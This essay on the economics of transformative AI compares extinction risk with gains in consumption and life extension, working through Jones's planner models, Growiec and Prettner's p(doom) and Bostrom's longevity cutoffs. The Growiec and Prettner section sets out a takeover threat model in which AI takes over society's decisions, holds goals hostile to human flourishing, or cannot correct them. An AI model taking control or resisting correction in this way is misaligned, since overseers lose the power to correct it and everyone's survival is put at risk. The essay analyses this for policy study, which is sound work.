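# Extinction risk and radical life extension in the economics of transformative AI

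## The question and the concepts it needs

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, such as by automating most work and research. Economists have mostly studied how it would affect growth and wages. Their models usually leave out two other possible outcomes. One is human extinction, which could follow if people build systems more capable than themselves and fail to control them. The other is radical life extension, in which medicine lengthens healthy life by many decades or more, which AI could make possible by speeding up biological research. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, raises both prospects in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and that developers could lose control of it. A small group of economists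 and philosophers now asks whether outcomes of this size outweigh ordinary differences in wealth when people, firms and governments decide what to save, what to invest in and whether to develop the technology.

A 35-year-old woman expects transformative AI within twenty years. By 55, she and everyone else may be dead. She may instead have stopped ageing and have centuries in which to spend her wealth. Or AI may have fallen short of expectations, and she will have aged normally and need to pay for retirement. She has to decide now how much to save and how to invest it, and the same savings must cover all of these futures.

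Advice about saving for retirement conflicts. Fortune (2026) reported Elon Musk's claim that abundance from AI and robots will make retirement saving irrelevant. Denkenberger (2025), in *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, proposes a rule of thumb in which people multiply the amount they would normally save by the probability that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time they retire. The rule makes sense only if savings have little value once transformative AI exists, and Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect nearly the reverse. They argue that full automation will probably make inequality grow without end, so that the heirs of today's most patient AI investors end up owning almost everything. Their forecast assumes that humans survive and that courts still respect old property claims.

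### Three decisions

The saver is one person among billions, so her pension decisions don't affect the chance of extinction or the date at which somebody cures ageing. She can only change how much money she has in each possible future, so she needs to know in which of them an extra dollar would do her the most good.

When a society decides whether and when to deploy AI, its choice changes the probabilities of extinction and of radical life extension. It should count every life lost in a catastrophe and every life lengthened by new medicine. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, treats this choice as a trade-off between faster growth and a risk to everyone's survival. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares it to a gravely ill patient's decision about dangerous surgery.

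Spending to lower the risk is another separate choice. A government or a company can pay for research on controlling AI systems, or for testing and security, to lower the chance of disaster from the same technology. Debates about AI often confuse this with the deployment choice, as though the danger were a fixed property of the technology. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues instead that people can change the size of the risk, so they have to ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it.

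People who agree on all the facts can still make these decisions differently, and much of what follows explains why. An outcome can dominate total welfare and still barely affect a particular choice. Suppose the saver puts a 10 percent chance on extinction by her 55th birthday. Extinction would be by far the worst thing in her future, but the risk doesn't help her choose between two funds, since both would be useless to her if she were dead. It may still affect how much she saves in total. For a government that could halve the risk, that 10 percent might be the only number that matters.

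The deployment choice became a political issue in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. On 30 November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its latest model by at least six weeks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At the same time, Amodei called for an industry slowdown but again rejected a full pause.

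### Adding up a life

Economists usually compare uncertain prospects by their expected utility. They give each outcome a number for how good it is, multiply that number by the outcome's probability and add up the results. A prospect with a 90 percent chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 10 percent chance of one worth 0 has an expected utility of 9. A person who follows this rule would choose that prospect over a guaranteed 8 but not over a guaranteed 9.5.

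Models of life-and-death choices use flow utility, which is the wellbeing assigned to one year of life at a given level of consumption (what a person spends on goods and services), and they assign zero to death. If a year at the saver's present standard of living counts as 6, then forty more such years count as 240, so dying tomorrow means losing 240.

Assigning death a value of zero is a convention. Jones calls it a free normalization, since only the difference between the value of life and the value of death matters. A modeller could pick any other number for death, shift the value of life by the same amount and leave every comparison unchanged. The convention does not account for how the saver dies or what she hopes will happen to her children afterwards, so a modeller who cares about these has to add them separately.

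The number of years to add up depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance per year of an event, given that it has not yet happened. If the hazard of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent a year, the saver has about an 82 percent chance of getting through the next twenty years without one. This is higher than the 80 percent that simple subtraction would give, because only those who have survived so far face the next year's risk. When a person's hazard of death stays constant at some rate m, her expected remaining life is 1/m years, so a hazard of 2.5 percent a year gives 40 years. Real human mortality rises steeply through adult life, and in these models ending ageing means stopping that rise.

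Indefinite life in this sense is long but finite. Bostrom puts the mortality of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries at 0.05 to 0.08 percent a year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. If medicine permanently held everyone's mortality at 0.07 percent a year, expected remaining life would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. This figure is rough, since his range implies anywhere from 1,250 to 2,000 years. Individual lifespans would also vary widely around the average. At 0.07 percent, half of all people would die within about 990 years, a little over a third would live more than another 1,400, and fewer than one in a thousand would live another 10,000.

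Bostrom considers his figure conservative because advanced AI might also prevent accidents and infections. Other dangers could lower it. Small risks from separate causes add together, so a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a disaster that threatened the whole population would bring the total yearly risk of death to 0.17 percent and life expectancy to about 590 years. Without ageing, risks that barely affect an ordinary lifespan determine how long people live.

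Pure time preference, written ρ, is the yearly rate at which a person or a planner discounts future wellbeing merely because it comes later. At 3 percent, a year of life 24 years from now counts about half as much as a year now, and one a century away counts about a twentieth as much. Bostrom separates ρ from the chance of dying before the later year. The hazard rate already covers that chance, so including it in ρ would count mortality twice. Philosophers and economists dispute whether pure time preference is reasonable at all, and the answer matters far more for a lifespan of 1,400 years than for one of 80.

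### What money adds to a year

It remains to say how flow utility depends on consumption. The standard formula in macroeconomics has constant relative risk aversion, meaning that a person's attitude to a gamble over, say, a tenth of her consumption is the same whether she is rich or poor:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here c is consumption, and γ, the curvature, determines how fast the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Each doubling of c divides the value of one more dollar by 2 to the power γ, so with γ = 2 the value falls to a quarter. When γ = 1 the formula divides by zero, so economists use its limiting case, u(c) = ū + log c (the natural logarithm), under which doubling consumption halves the value of one more dollar.

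In the table below, consumption of 1 is the US average today. Jones calibrates the constants to 6 and 7, which makes a year at that average worth the same under both curves.

| Consumption | log c | 6 + log c | −1/c (γ = 2) | 7 − 1/c (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 5.31 | −2 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | −1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 6.69 | −0.5 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 8.30 | −0.1 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 12.91 | −0.001 | 6.999 |

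The fourth column shows why the formula needs the constant ū. When γ is above 1, the term c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) is negative at every level of consumption. Since death is set at zero, a model without the constant would assign even the richest life a lower utility than death, and extinction would count as an improvement. The logarithm without the constant has a milder form of this problem, because it gives the average American a utility of zero, the same as death, and anyone poorer a negative utility.

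Most models of saving leave out ū, which is harmless because the saver's choices in these models don't affect how long she lives. Adding 7 to the utility of every year under every option therefore doesn't change how the options rank. The constant matters when a choice changes somebody's chance of survival. When γ is above 1, ū is also the utility ceiling, so the values in the last column approach 7 as consumption rises but never reach it. The logarithmic column has no ceiling, although it rises very slowly.

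Economists estimate ū from what people pay for safety. The value of a statistical life is the money people give up to avoid small risks of death, scaled up to one expected death. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is the $10 million they pay in total. Jones uses about that figure for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, or $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

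To get from there to ū, Jones writes the value of a year of life as v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)·c), where u′(c) is marginal utility, the extra wellbeing from one more unit of consumption. Dividing by u′(c) converts wellbeing into money, and dividing by c expresses that money in years of consumption. At c = 1, marginal utility is 1 under both curves in the table, so v = ū in the logarithmic case and v = ū − 1 when γ = 2. Setting v to 6 therefore gives ū = 6 in the logarithmic case and ū = 7 when γ = 2.

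This calibration is based on one point, the average American today, and becomes less reliable further from it. At low consumption, 7 − 1/c reaches zero at one-seventh of the US average, roughly $5,700 a year. A large part of the world's population lives on less, and the formula is not evidence that they would be better off dead. At very high consumption, there is no behaviour to observe. The $10 million figure comes from people trading modest sums against tiny risks. It is not a price at which anybody would accept certain death, and it doesn't determine how much a thousandfold increase in consumption would be worth to someone who might die in the attempt to get it. Two economists can agree on every figure for today's average American and still value a year at that higher consumption differently, at nearly 13 with γ = 1 or just under 7 with γ = 2.

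## How much risk of death extra wealth is worth

Suppose AI would make everybody permanently richer but might also kill them all at once. Whether people should accept that trade depends on how they weigh consumption against survival. The value of a year of life, v(c), measures this as the rate at which a person would exchange a small risk of death for a small rise in consumption.

Take a woman who expects to consume c every year for the rest of her life. Somebody offers to raise her consumption permanently by a small fraction x, in return for a small probability p of dying immediately. For a small raise, her utility in each year goes up by about u′(c)·c·x. Her expected loss, per year of remaining life, is p·u(c). She is indifferent when the two are equal:

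p·u(c) = u′(c)·c·x, so x/p = u(c)/(u′(c)·c) = v(c)

At v = 6, she accepts a 1 percent chance of death only if her consumption rises by about 6 percent for life. The number of years she has left does not affect this figure, because a longer life increases her possible gain and her possible loss in the same proportion.

Jones got his figure of 6 by dividing a $10 million value of a statistical life by 40 years of consumption at $40,000 a year. More recent inputs give a similar answer. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $13.2 million for 2023 (and $14.2 million for 2025), and Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, puts American consumption per person in 2023 at $56,000. The 2023 figures give a v of 5.9 over 40 years. Jones keeps the $10 million value in that paper, which would lower v to about 4.5 with the newer consumption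 figure.

How later years are valued matters more than which official figure is used. Spreading the money evenly assumes that a year of life at 79 counts as much as a year at 41. If a 40-year-old discounts future years at 3 percent, her 40 remaining years are worth only about 23 undiscounted ones, and the original $10 million implies a v of nearly 11.

### A single gamble

The exchange rate between wealth and risk of death for small trades doesn't determine whether a large trade is worthwhile. Suppose a technology kills everyone immediately with probability p, and otherwise multiplies everyone's consumption by k permanently. With today's consumption set at 1, going ahead is better if (1 − p)·u(k) is larger than u(1). The risk cutoff, the highest probability of extinction at which going ahead is still worthwhile under a given model, is therefore 1 − u(1)/u(k).

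With γ = 2, utility is 6 today and cannot exceed 7. Doubling consumption raises utility to 6.5, so the largest acceptable risk of death is 1 − 6/6.5, or 7.7 percent. Unlimited consumption raises utility to 7 and the acceptable risk to 14.3 percent. The table applies the same calculation to other curves, all with v = 6 today. The figures follow from Jones's calibration but are not results from his paper.

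| Curvature γ | Doubling | Tenfold gain | Hundredfold gain | Unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithm) | 10.4% | 27.7% | 43.4% | any risk below 100% |
| 1.5 | 8.9% | 18.6% | 23.1% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 13.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 7.6% | 7.7% | 7.7% |

People who disagree about γ would accept fairly similar risks for a doubling of wealth, but they would differ much more over the enormous gains that forecasts of transformative AI often involve. When γ is above 1, the acceptable risk in the last column equals 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v), and a modest gain already brings it much of the way to that value. Somebody with γ = 2 who learns that AI would make her a million times richer, rather than ten times, should accept barely any more risk.

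### Using AI year by year

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, the journal version of his working paper, asks when society should continue with AI despite the danger and when it should stop. His simpler model has a social planner, a hypothetical decision-maker who maximises everyone's total expected utility. The planner chooses the number of years, T, for which to run the AI. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g and carries a hazard δ of human extinction. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀·e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount forever. With N people and pure time preference ρ, expected welfare is

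e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀·e^(gT))

One more year of AI adds a fraction g to consumption and a probability δ of losing everything. By the exchange rate derived above, the extra year is worth the risk as long as δ·v(c) is below g. Since v rises as people get richer, the planner eventually reaches a level of consumption c* at which

v(c*) = g/δ

and stops there. Neither N nor ρ appears in the rule. A lecture summary by Markus' Academy (2023), a Princeton seminar series, gives the intuition that the planner uses AI until the value of the lives lost at the margin exceeds the gain from growth. A larger population means more possible victims but equally more people who benefit. Discounting also scales both sides equally, because each option gives people a constant level of utility forever.

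Jones sets g at 10 percent a year, a deliberately generous assumption about AI that is five times the growth rate of American incomes over the past 150 years. He tries 1 and 2 percent for δ, values he says he made up. When δ is 1 percent, g/δ is 10, so the planner continues until v has risen from 6 to 10.

Under log utility, v = 6 + log c, so log c has to rise by 4, which means consumption has to grow 55-fold. At 10 percent growth this takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. For comparison, American GDP per person has grown roughly 18-fold since 1870.

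With γ = 2, v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57 percent. The planner stops after four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of 4 percent. With γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, with consumption up 27 percent and a total risk of 2 percent. The growth rate, the yearly danger and the value of life today are the same in all these cases, so the difference between a 2 percent risk and a 33 percent one is due entirely to γ.

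At a yearly risk of 2 percent, g/δ falls to 5. Life today is already worth 6, so the planner never turns the AI on. In general, whether to start depends only on whether δ is below g/6, which is about 1.7 percent a year at this growth rate. Curvature affects only when to stop. The change between 1 and 2 percent is steep but continuous. At 1.5 percent, a planner with log utility would run the AI for almost seven years and accept a total risk of 9.5 percent.

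Under log utility, a lower yearly risk leads the planner to accept a higher total risk of extinction, because each further doubling of consumption is worth as much as the one before. By the same formula, at a risk of half a percent a year, the planner should continue for 140 years, until consumption has grown 1.2 million-fold and the total chance of extinction has reached 50 percent. With γ = 2, halving the yearly risk raises the total only from about 4 percent to about 5 percent.

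### Betting once on faster growth

In Jones's richer model, society can adopt AI and grow faster, but adoption carries a one-time probability of extinction. Declining is also a reasonable option, since consumption still grows at 2 percent a year. Welfare adds up the utility of everyone alive at each date, so births partly offset pure time preference while deaths add to it. With his numbers, the planner discounts future utility at 2 percent a year.

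If AI raises growth to 10 percent, the risk cutoff is 4.9 percent with γ = 2 and 1.9 percent with γ = 3. Jones also considers a singularity, which he models as consumption becoming infinite immediately, but this raises the cutoffs only to 7.1 and 2.6 percent. With γ = 1.01, which is very close to log utility, the cutoffs are 35 percent for fast growth and 93 percent for a singularity. All of these figures assume that AI leaves mortality unchanged. If AI also lengthens life, the cutoffs for γ = 2 and γ = 3 rise sharply.

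With γ = 2, unlimited consumption justified a 14.3 percent risk in the single gamble, exactly twice the 7.1 percent in this model. The risk is lower here because people who refuse AI keep getting richer, whereas people who refuse the single gamble stay at today's consumption. At γ = 2, the utility of a year falls short of the ceiling by 1/c. This shortfall is 1 today, and ordinary growth reduces it by 2 percent a year even without AI.

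In a stagnant economy, the shortfall stays at 1, which adds up to 1/0.02 = 50 when discounted at 2 percent a year. In a growing economy, the shortfall also shrinks by 2 percent a year, so it adds up to 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25. A singularity would remove the shortfall altogether, so these totals are what it is worth in each case. Life at the ceiling adds up to 7/0.02 = 350. The acceptable risk is therefore 25/350, or 7.1 percent, in a growing economy and 50/350, or 14.3 percent, in a stagnant one.

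By the same calculation, growth of 10 percent a year, though finite, would still give people about two-thirds of the benefit of infinite wealth. The remaining shortfall adds up to about 8, so they get 17 of the possible 25. Jones told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that growth at this rate "would be just as good as a singularity", which overstates what his own calibration implies.

### Growiec and Prettner on p(doom)

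Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a much stricter result in *The Economics of p(doom)* (latest version 24 April 2026). P(doom) is informal shorthand for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

They divide the path to catastrophe into four events. AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people arrives with probability p₁. Given that, it takes over society's main decisions with probability p₂. Its goals then conflict with human flourishing with probability p₃. If its goals are right at first, there is still a probability p₄ that it cannot correct them when circumstances change, a failing they call non-corrigibility. Putting these together gives

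p(doom) = p₁·p₂·p₃ + p₁·p₂·(1 − p₃)·p₄

If each of the four probabilities is one half, p(doom) is about 19 percent. Growiec and Prettner ask how much of this risk a planner should tolerate, and they make no forecast of their own.

In their scenarios, growth can explode only if AI takes over, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. The largest benefits and the danger of extinction therefore occur in the same scenario. Someone who believes people could get most of the growth while keeping control would face a much easier choice than their planner does.

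The planner compares W₀, total welfare when humans stay in charge and consumption grows at 1.75 percent a year, with W_A, total welfare under an AI that has the right goals and keeps them. In the simplest case, an AI with the wrong goals kills everyone immediately, so the planner builds AI only if (1 − p₃)·W_A is larger than W₀. In the paper's baseline, γ (written θ in the paper) is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent and AI raises growth to 30 percent a year. The highest acceptable risk is then 0.28 percent. The table of results and the closing discussion both support this figure, and the 0.0028 percent given in one passage is a slip.

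Later catastrophes are easier to tolerate, because people enjoy some years of abundance first and the planner discounts future losses. The baseline planner would build an AI that was certain to end humanity eventually, provided that people had at least 196 years first. If the chance of immediate extinction were 0.003 percent, the planner would also accept up to a 1.2 percent chance that a non-corrigible AI ends humanity after 50 years. If the yearly hazard keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner refuses to build AI at any level of risk large enough to show up in the calculations.

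The results depend heavily on the curvature of utility, γ. For immediate extinction, with growth and discounting at their baseline values, the planner accepts any risk short of certainty when γ = 0.7, a risk of up to 45 percent when γ = 1, and a risk of up to about 0.001 percent when γ = 2.

Curvature explains only part of this collapse. Growiec and Prettner use the utility function (c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), which is zero when consumption is 1, a level they interpret as bare subsistence. They don't match the function to what people pay for safety. Their published cutoffs imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times subsistence. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, some 70 times Jones's figure. Under his other assumptions, the value of a statistical life would be nearly $700 million.

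The last column below shows their cases recalculated with the value of a year of life set at 6 and the same growth and discount rates. They do not report these figures, which are calculated from their model.

| Curvature γ | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Cutoff in Growiec and Prettner | Cutoff with v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
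| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

Tolerance for risk still falls considerably as γ rises from 1 to 2. But most of the drop to 0.28 percent, and nearly all of the further drop to 0.001, occurs because the value of life becomes implausibly large as γ increases. If the paper had set subsistence at one-sixteenth of present consumption, its baseline would have matched Jones's value of 6. The paper's conclusion that curvature is decisive holds under both calibrations, but the 0.28 percent figure depends on the paper's own calibration, so it is not a reliable estimate of the risk that ordinary attitudes to safety would justify.

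### How good is the evidence?

Growiec and Prettner prefer a γ above 1 because most of the empirical estimates they cite, from work by the economists Hall, Chetty and Guvenen, support this. In the standard formula, γ describes both how much people dislike financial risk and how reluctant they are to shift consumption between years, so economists can use evidence about saving to estimate attitudes to gambles. But the estimates concern individuals, and it is unclear whether they also apply to humanity's attitude to its own extinction, which Growiec and Prettner call uncharted territory. They add that a few political leaders or company heads, who may have an unusual appetite for risk, will probably make the decision.

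To support using γ above 1, Jones mentions a large economics literature that does so. He also finds it unappealing that a planner with γ of 1 or less would accept any risk short of certain annihilation in return for infinite consumption. Many readers will agree, but that is a judgement about the conclusion rather than a measurement of anyone's preferences.

The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) cites job choices and consumer purchases as decisions in which people consider the prevention of injury and death. These decisions involve actual trades between money and life, but they don't settle the question because the risks are usually tiny, and at tiny risks all the curves imply almost the same payment. Suppose someone who consumes $40,000 a year is offered money to take a 1-in-10,000 chance of immediate death. She would need an extra $24.01 a year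 for life under log utility and $24.02 with γ = 2, a difference too small for any wage study to detect.

The curves differ much only at risks larger than those people are observed trading in markets. To accept a 1 percent chance of death, she would need 6.2 percent more consumption under log utility and 6.5 percent more with γ = 2. For a 10 percent chance, her consumption would have to almost double under log utility and triple with γ = 2. For a 20 percent chance, she would need about four and a half times her present consumption under log utility, while with γ = 2 no amount would be enough. A value of a statistical life can therefore be used to set v at about 6, but not to tell which of these answers is right.

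The amount people would pay to avoid a risk of death also doesn't rise in proportion to the risk. Jones multiplies $10 million by 1 percent to estimate that an average American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. That is more than a year's GDP per person, though she could spread it over many years. The same multiplication implies that she would pay $1 million to avoid a 10 percent risk, or 62.5 percent of her consumption over 40 years at $40,000 a year. But each dollar she gives up makes the next one harder to spare, so with γ = 2 she would sacrifice only 37.5 percent of her lifetime consumption to remove that risk. Proportional scaling therefore overstates what people would pay to escape a large danger and understates what they would demand for accepting one.

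### Rich and poor

The acceptable risk also differs widely between people, which a calculation for the average American doesn't show. Jones points out that v rises with consumption, so the poor should be more willing than the rich to risk their lives for much higher living standards. How much more willing again depends on curvature. The table applies his formula to consumption levels from half to ten times the US average.

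| Yearly consumption | v under log utility | v with γ = 2 | Highest risk worth taking for unlimited consumption, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 28.6% |
| $40,000 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 14.3% |
| $80,000 | 6.7 | 13.0 | 7.1% |
| $400,000 | 8.3 | 69.0 | 1.4% |

With γ = 2, someone who spends $400,000 a year already has a utility of 6.9 out of a possible 7, so even infinite wealth would add little. In the year-by-year model with 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, anyone consuming more than about $63,000 would refuse to take the risk at all. Under log utility, that threshold is about $2.2 million, so nearly everyone would take it.

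The formula stops making sense at very low incomes. Jones cites the economist Sherwin Rosen, who argued that v should not fall below 1, since a person would surely give up her consumption to avoid a death that would take it from her anyway. With γ = 2, v is below 1 for incomes under about $11,400 a year. We therefore can't use the model to estimate how much danger the world's poorest people would accept.

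People can decide individually whether to take a dangerous job, but everyone faces the same risk of extinction. Suppose half the population consumes $20,000 a year and the other half $60,000. With γ = 2, the poorer half would accept an extinction risk of up to 28.6 percent in return for unlimited consumption for all, and the richer half no more than 9.5 percent. A planner who counts everyone's utility equally would accept up to 19 percent. If the actual risk were 15 percent, this planner would accept it against the wishes of the richer half. An economist who modelled everyone as consuming the average of $40,000 would get a cutoff of 14.3 percent and recommend against taking the risk.

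These comparisons also assume that the gains reach everybody. If AI leaves a small group of investors' heirs owning almost everything, as Trammell and Patel expect, the poor would face the same chance of death as the rich for a much smaller reward. Their greater willingness to gamble on becoming rich would then be no reason to deploy AI.

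## What a much longer life is worth

Most of the risk cutoffs so far are calculated with today's death rates. If AI also lengthened life, the extra years would keep their value however rich people became. Suppose a woman has 40 years to live, consumes the US average and has γ = 2. Each year gives her a flow utility of 6, and unlimited consumption would raise this to 7. Over 40 years, unlimited consumption would add 40 units of utility, less than the 42 she would get from seven more years at her present standard of living.

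### Halving the death rate

Jones writes that reductions in mortality are "in the same units" as extinction risk. Both change people's chances of being alive in a given year, so the curvature of utility over consumption hardly affects how much extinction risk they would accept for lower mortality. In his year-by-year model, a person who faces a yearly extinction hazard δ and a yearly hazard m of dying from anything else survives T years with probability e^(−(δ+m)T), so only the sum of the two hazards matters to her. If AI carried a 0.5 percent yearly risk of extinction but lowered other yearly mortality from 1 to 0.5 percent, her chance of surviving each year would stay the same, and any growth in consumption would be pure gain.

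Jones considers the same fall in mortality, from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, in the model where society bets once on AI. This doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest extinction risk his planner would accept. The second and fourth columns are his results. The third applies his formula to an AI that halves mortality while consumption keeps growing at its usual 2 percent.

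| Curvature γ | 10% growth, same mortality | Half the mortality, same growth | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 28.3% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25.4% | 26.5% |

People who disagree about γ reach very different conclusions about growth but nearly the same one about longer lives. The planner discounts future utility at 2 percent a year, half of it because of mortality, so a constant utility of 1 a year adds up to 1/0.02 = 50. Halving mortality lowers the discount rate to 1.5 percent and raises the total to 1/0.015, or about 67. Risking 50 to get 67 is worthwhile if the risk is below 25 percent. The cutoffs in the third column are slightly higher because people are richer in the years they gain. With γ = 2, once lives are longer, even infinite consumption raises the cutoff only from 29.0 to 30.4 percent.

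A planner who discounts the future less usually accepts less risk, because extinction then destroys more of what she values. Jones lowers the discount rate before mortality from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, which can be negative in his model because births add to future welfare. For infinite consumption with γ = 2, this lowers the cutoff from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the cutoff from 30.4 to 91.2 percent. At the lower rate, the total discount rate including mortality is 0.05 percent with AI and 0.55 percent without it, so a constant utility of 1 a year adds up to 2,000 with AI and 182 without.

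The 91 percent depends heavily on population growth. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In another of his examples, the number of births stays constant, everyone lives twice as long with AI, and a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. Longer lives can therefore justify a very large risk without population growth, but nearly all of the difference between 50 and 91 percent comes from additional people.

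### Putting a price on added years

Economists were putting a money value on longer life well before anyone applied such estimates to AI. The standard approach, used in Sherwin Rosen's *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy* (1988), adds up the discounted expected utility of a person's remaining years. *The Value of Health and Longevity* (Murphy and Topel, 2006) values the increase in American longevity between 1970 and 2000 at about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly half of average GDP in that period. National income statistics omit this gain. Lower mortality from heart disease alone was worth about $1.5 trillion a year, and a further 1 percent fall in cancer mortality would be worth nearly $500 billion. *The Value of Life* (2006), a summary of the same research by the University of Chicago's business school, puts the gains in life expectancy since 1900 at over $1.2 million for the representative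 American in 2000.

*The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Robert Hall and Charles Jones, 2007) explains why societies spend a larger share of income on health as they get richer. In Bostrom's summary, extra consumption quickly loses value while extra years of life don't. This is why, with γ = 2, doubling the average American's consumption raises the value of a year of life from 6 to 13 years of consumption. By the same reasoning, a society made rich by AI would want to spend a large part of its new wealth on staying alive.

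Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021), in *The economic value of targeting aging*, calculated what Americans of various ages would pay for different ways of lengthening life, setting the value of a statistical life at $11.5 million. One hypothetical treatment slows the rise in mortality while health declines at the usual pace, so people spend their extra years increasingly ill. Another slows ageing itself and delays both illness and death. The table shows what a 40-year-old would pay for successive extra years of life expectancy.

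| Additional year | Longer life, usual decline in health | Slower ageing |
|---|---|---|
| First | $199,400 | $333,900 |
| Tenth | $149,100 | $286,300 |
| Twentieth | $105,900 | $236,100 |
| Thirtieth | $74,300 | $189,600 |

Each extra year is worth less than the one before, partly because it lies further in the future. The thirtieth extra year is worth 57 percent as much as the first if ageing slows, but 37 percent if health declines as usual. The model multiplies the utility of each year by a measure of health, so better health makes an additional year worth more. A longer life also gives people more time to benefit from better health. People plan more consumption and leisure for their later years if they expect to be healthy then, which makes those years even more valuable.

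Slowing ageing also has an advantage over curing a single disease. A man who survives a heart attack at 85 may die of cancer at 87, whereas slower ageing would lower both risks.

Scott and colleagues value slower ageing at $38 trillion if it adds one year to life expectancy and $367 trillion if it adds ten, counting the value to Americans of all ages and those not yet born. At an interest rate of 2 percent, the larger sum is equivalent to about $7.2 trillion a year, a third of US GDP in 2019. This sum is a measure of wellbeing in dollars, not a forecast of extra output. A second ten-year improvement in 2050 would be worth slightly more, $370 trillion, because more old people would be alive to benefit, although each person would value it less.

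*International gains to achieving healthy longevity*, a follow-up by Scott, Ashwin and colleagues covering several countries, values one more year of life expectancy at around 4 to 5 percent of GDP every year. The totals are very uncertain, though. An earlier study had valued a 2.2-year gain for Americans over 51 at $7.1 trillion. When Scott, Ellison and Sinclair restricted their model to people over 50 and allowed for differences in discounting and the value of a statistical life, they still got $21 trillion, three times as much. They attribute the remaining difference to the earlier study's assumption that ageing would slow gradually.

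### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom considers a far larger gain. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any person, and 1,400 years with it, unless it kills everyone when its developers launch it. If the probability of that is x, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that survivors had 60 years left, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or one third. Bostrom's formula also accounts for quality of life. If life after the launch were twice as good, the cutoff would rise from 33 to 67 percent in the 20-year case, but only from 97 to 99 percent in the 1,400-year case.

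Bostrom's figure of 97 percent is the extinction risk below which people would live longer on average. He doesn't claim that such a risk would be acceptable, and he warns that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. At a risk of 96 percent, life expectancy would rise from 40 to 56 years, but in 24 cases out of 25 everybody would die at once.

The cutoff also depends on age. By Scott and colleagues' figures, a 20-year-old American can expect to live 59 more years and an 80-year-old 8.4. With 1,400 years on offer, the cutoff is 96 percent for the 20-year-old and 99 percent for the 80-year-old. With 20 extra years on offer, it is 25 percent for the 20-year-old and 70 percent for the 80-year-old. Old people have fewer years to lose, so they have good reason to take risks that young people should refuse, and the gap between their cutoffs is much wider when the extension is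 modest.

Some people feel that anyone who reaches seventy or so has had a full life and would gain little from further centuries. Bostrom suspects that this "full cup" view confuses age with the illness, pain and loneliness that often accompany it today. In a 1998 study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. These patients wanted to stay alive even in poor health, but it doesn't follow that a healthy person of 300 would want another century as much.

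### Discounting the centuries

Bostrom's simple comparison values a year of life seven centuries from now as highly as next year. With pure time preference ρ and a constant death rate m, all the remaining years of a life are worth as much as 1/(ρ + m) years enjoyed now. If m₀ is the death rate without AI and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, the risk cutoff is

1 − (ρ + m₁)/(ρ + m₀)

With Jones's rates, this formula gives the same 25 percent as above. The next table applies it to Bostrom's starting point of 40 remaining years, which corresponds to a death rate of 2.5 percent.

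| Pure time preference ρ | 60 years | 200 years | 1,400 years | Life that never ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 80% | 97% | any risk below 100% |
| 1.5% | 21% | 50% | 61% | 63% |
| 3% | 15% | 36% | 44% | 45% |
| 5% | 11% | 27% | 32% | 33% |

At Bostrom's medium discount rate of 3 percent, 40 more years of life are worth 18.2 years enjoyed now, 1,400 years are worth 32.6, and a life without end is worth 33.3. Abolishing death would therefore add less than one such year to the value of living 1,400 years. Somebody who discounts at this rate has little reason to accept more danger for the prospect of 10,000 years instead of 1,000. Without discounting, the longer life is worth a good deal more, but the highest risk worth accepting can only rise from 97 percent towards 100.

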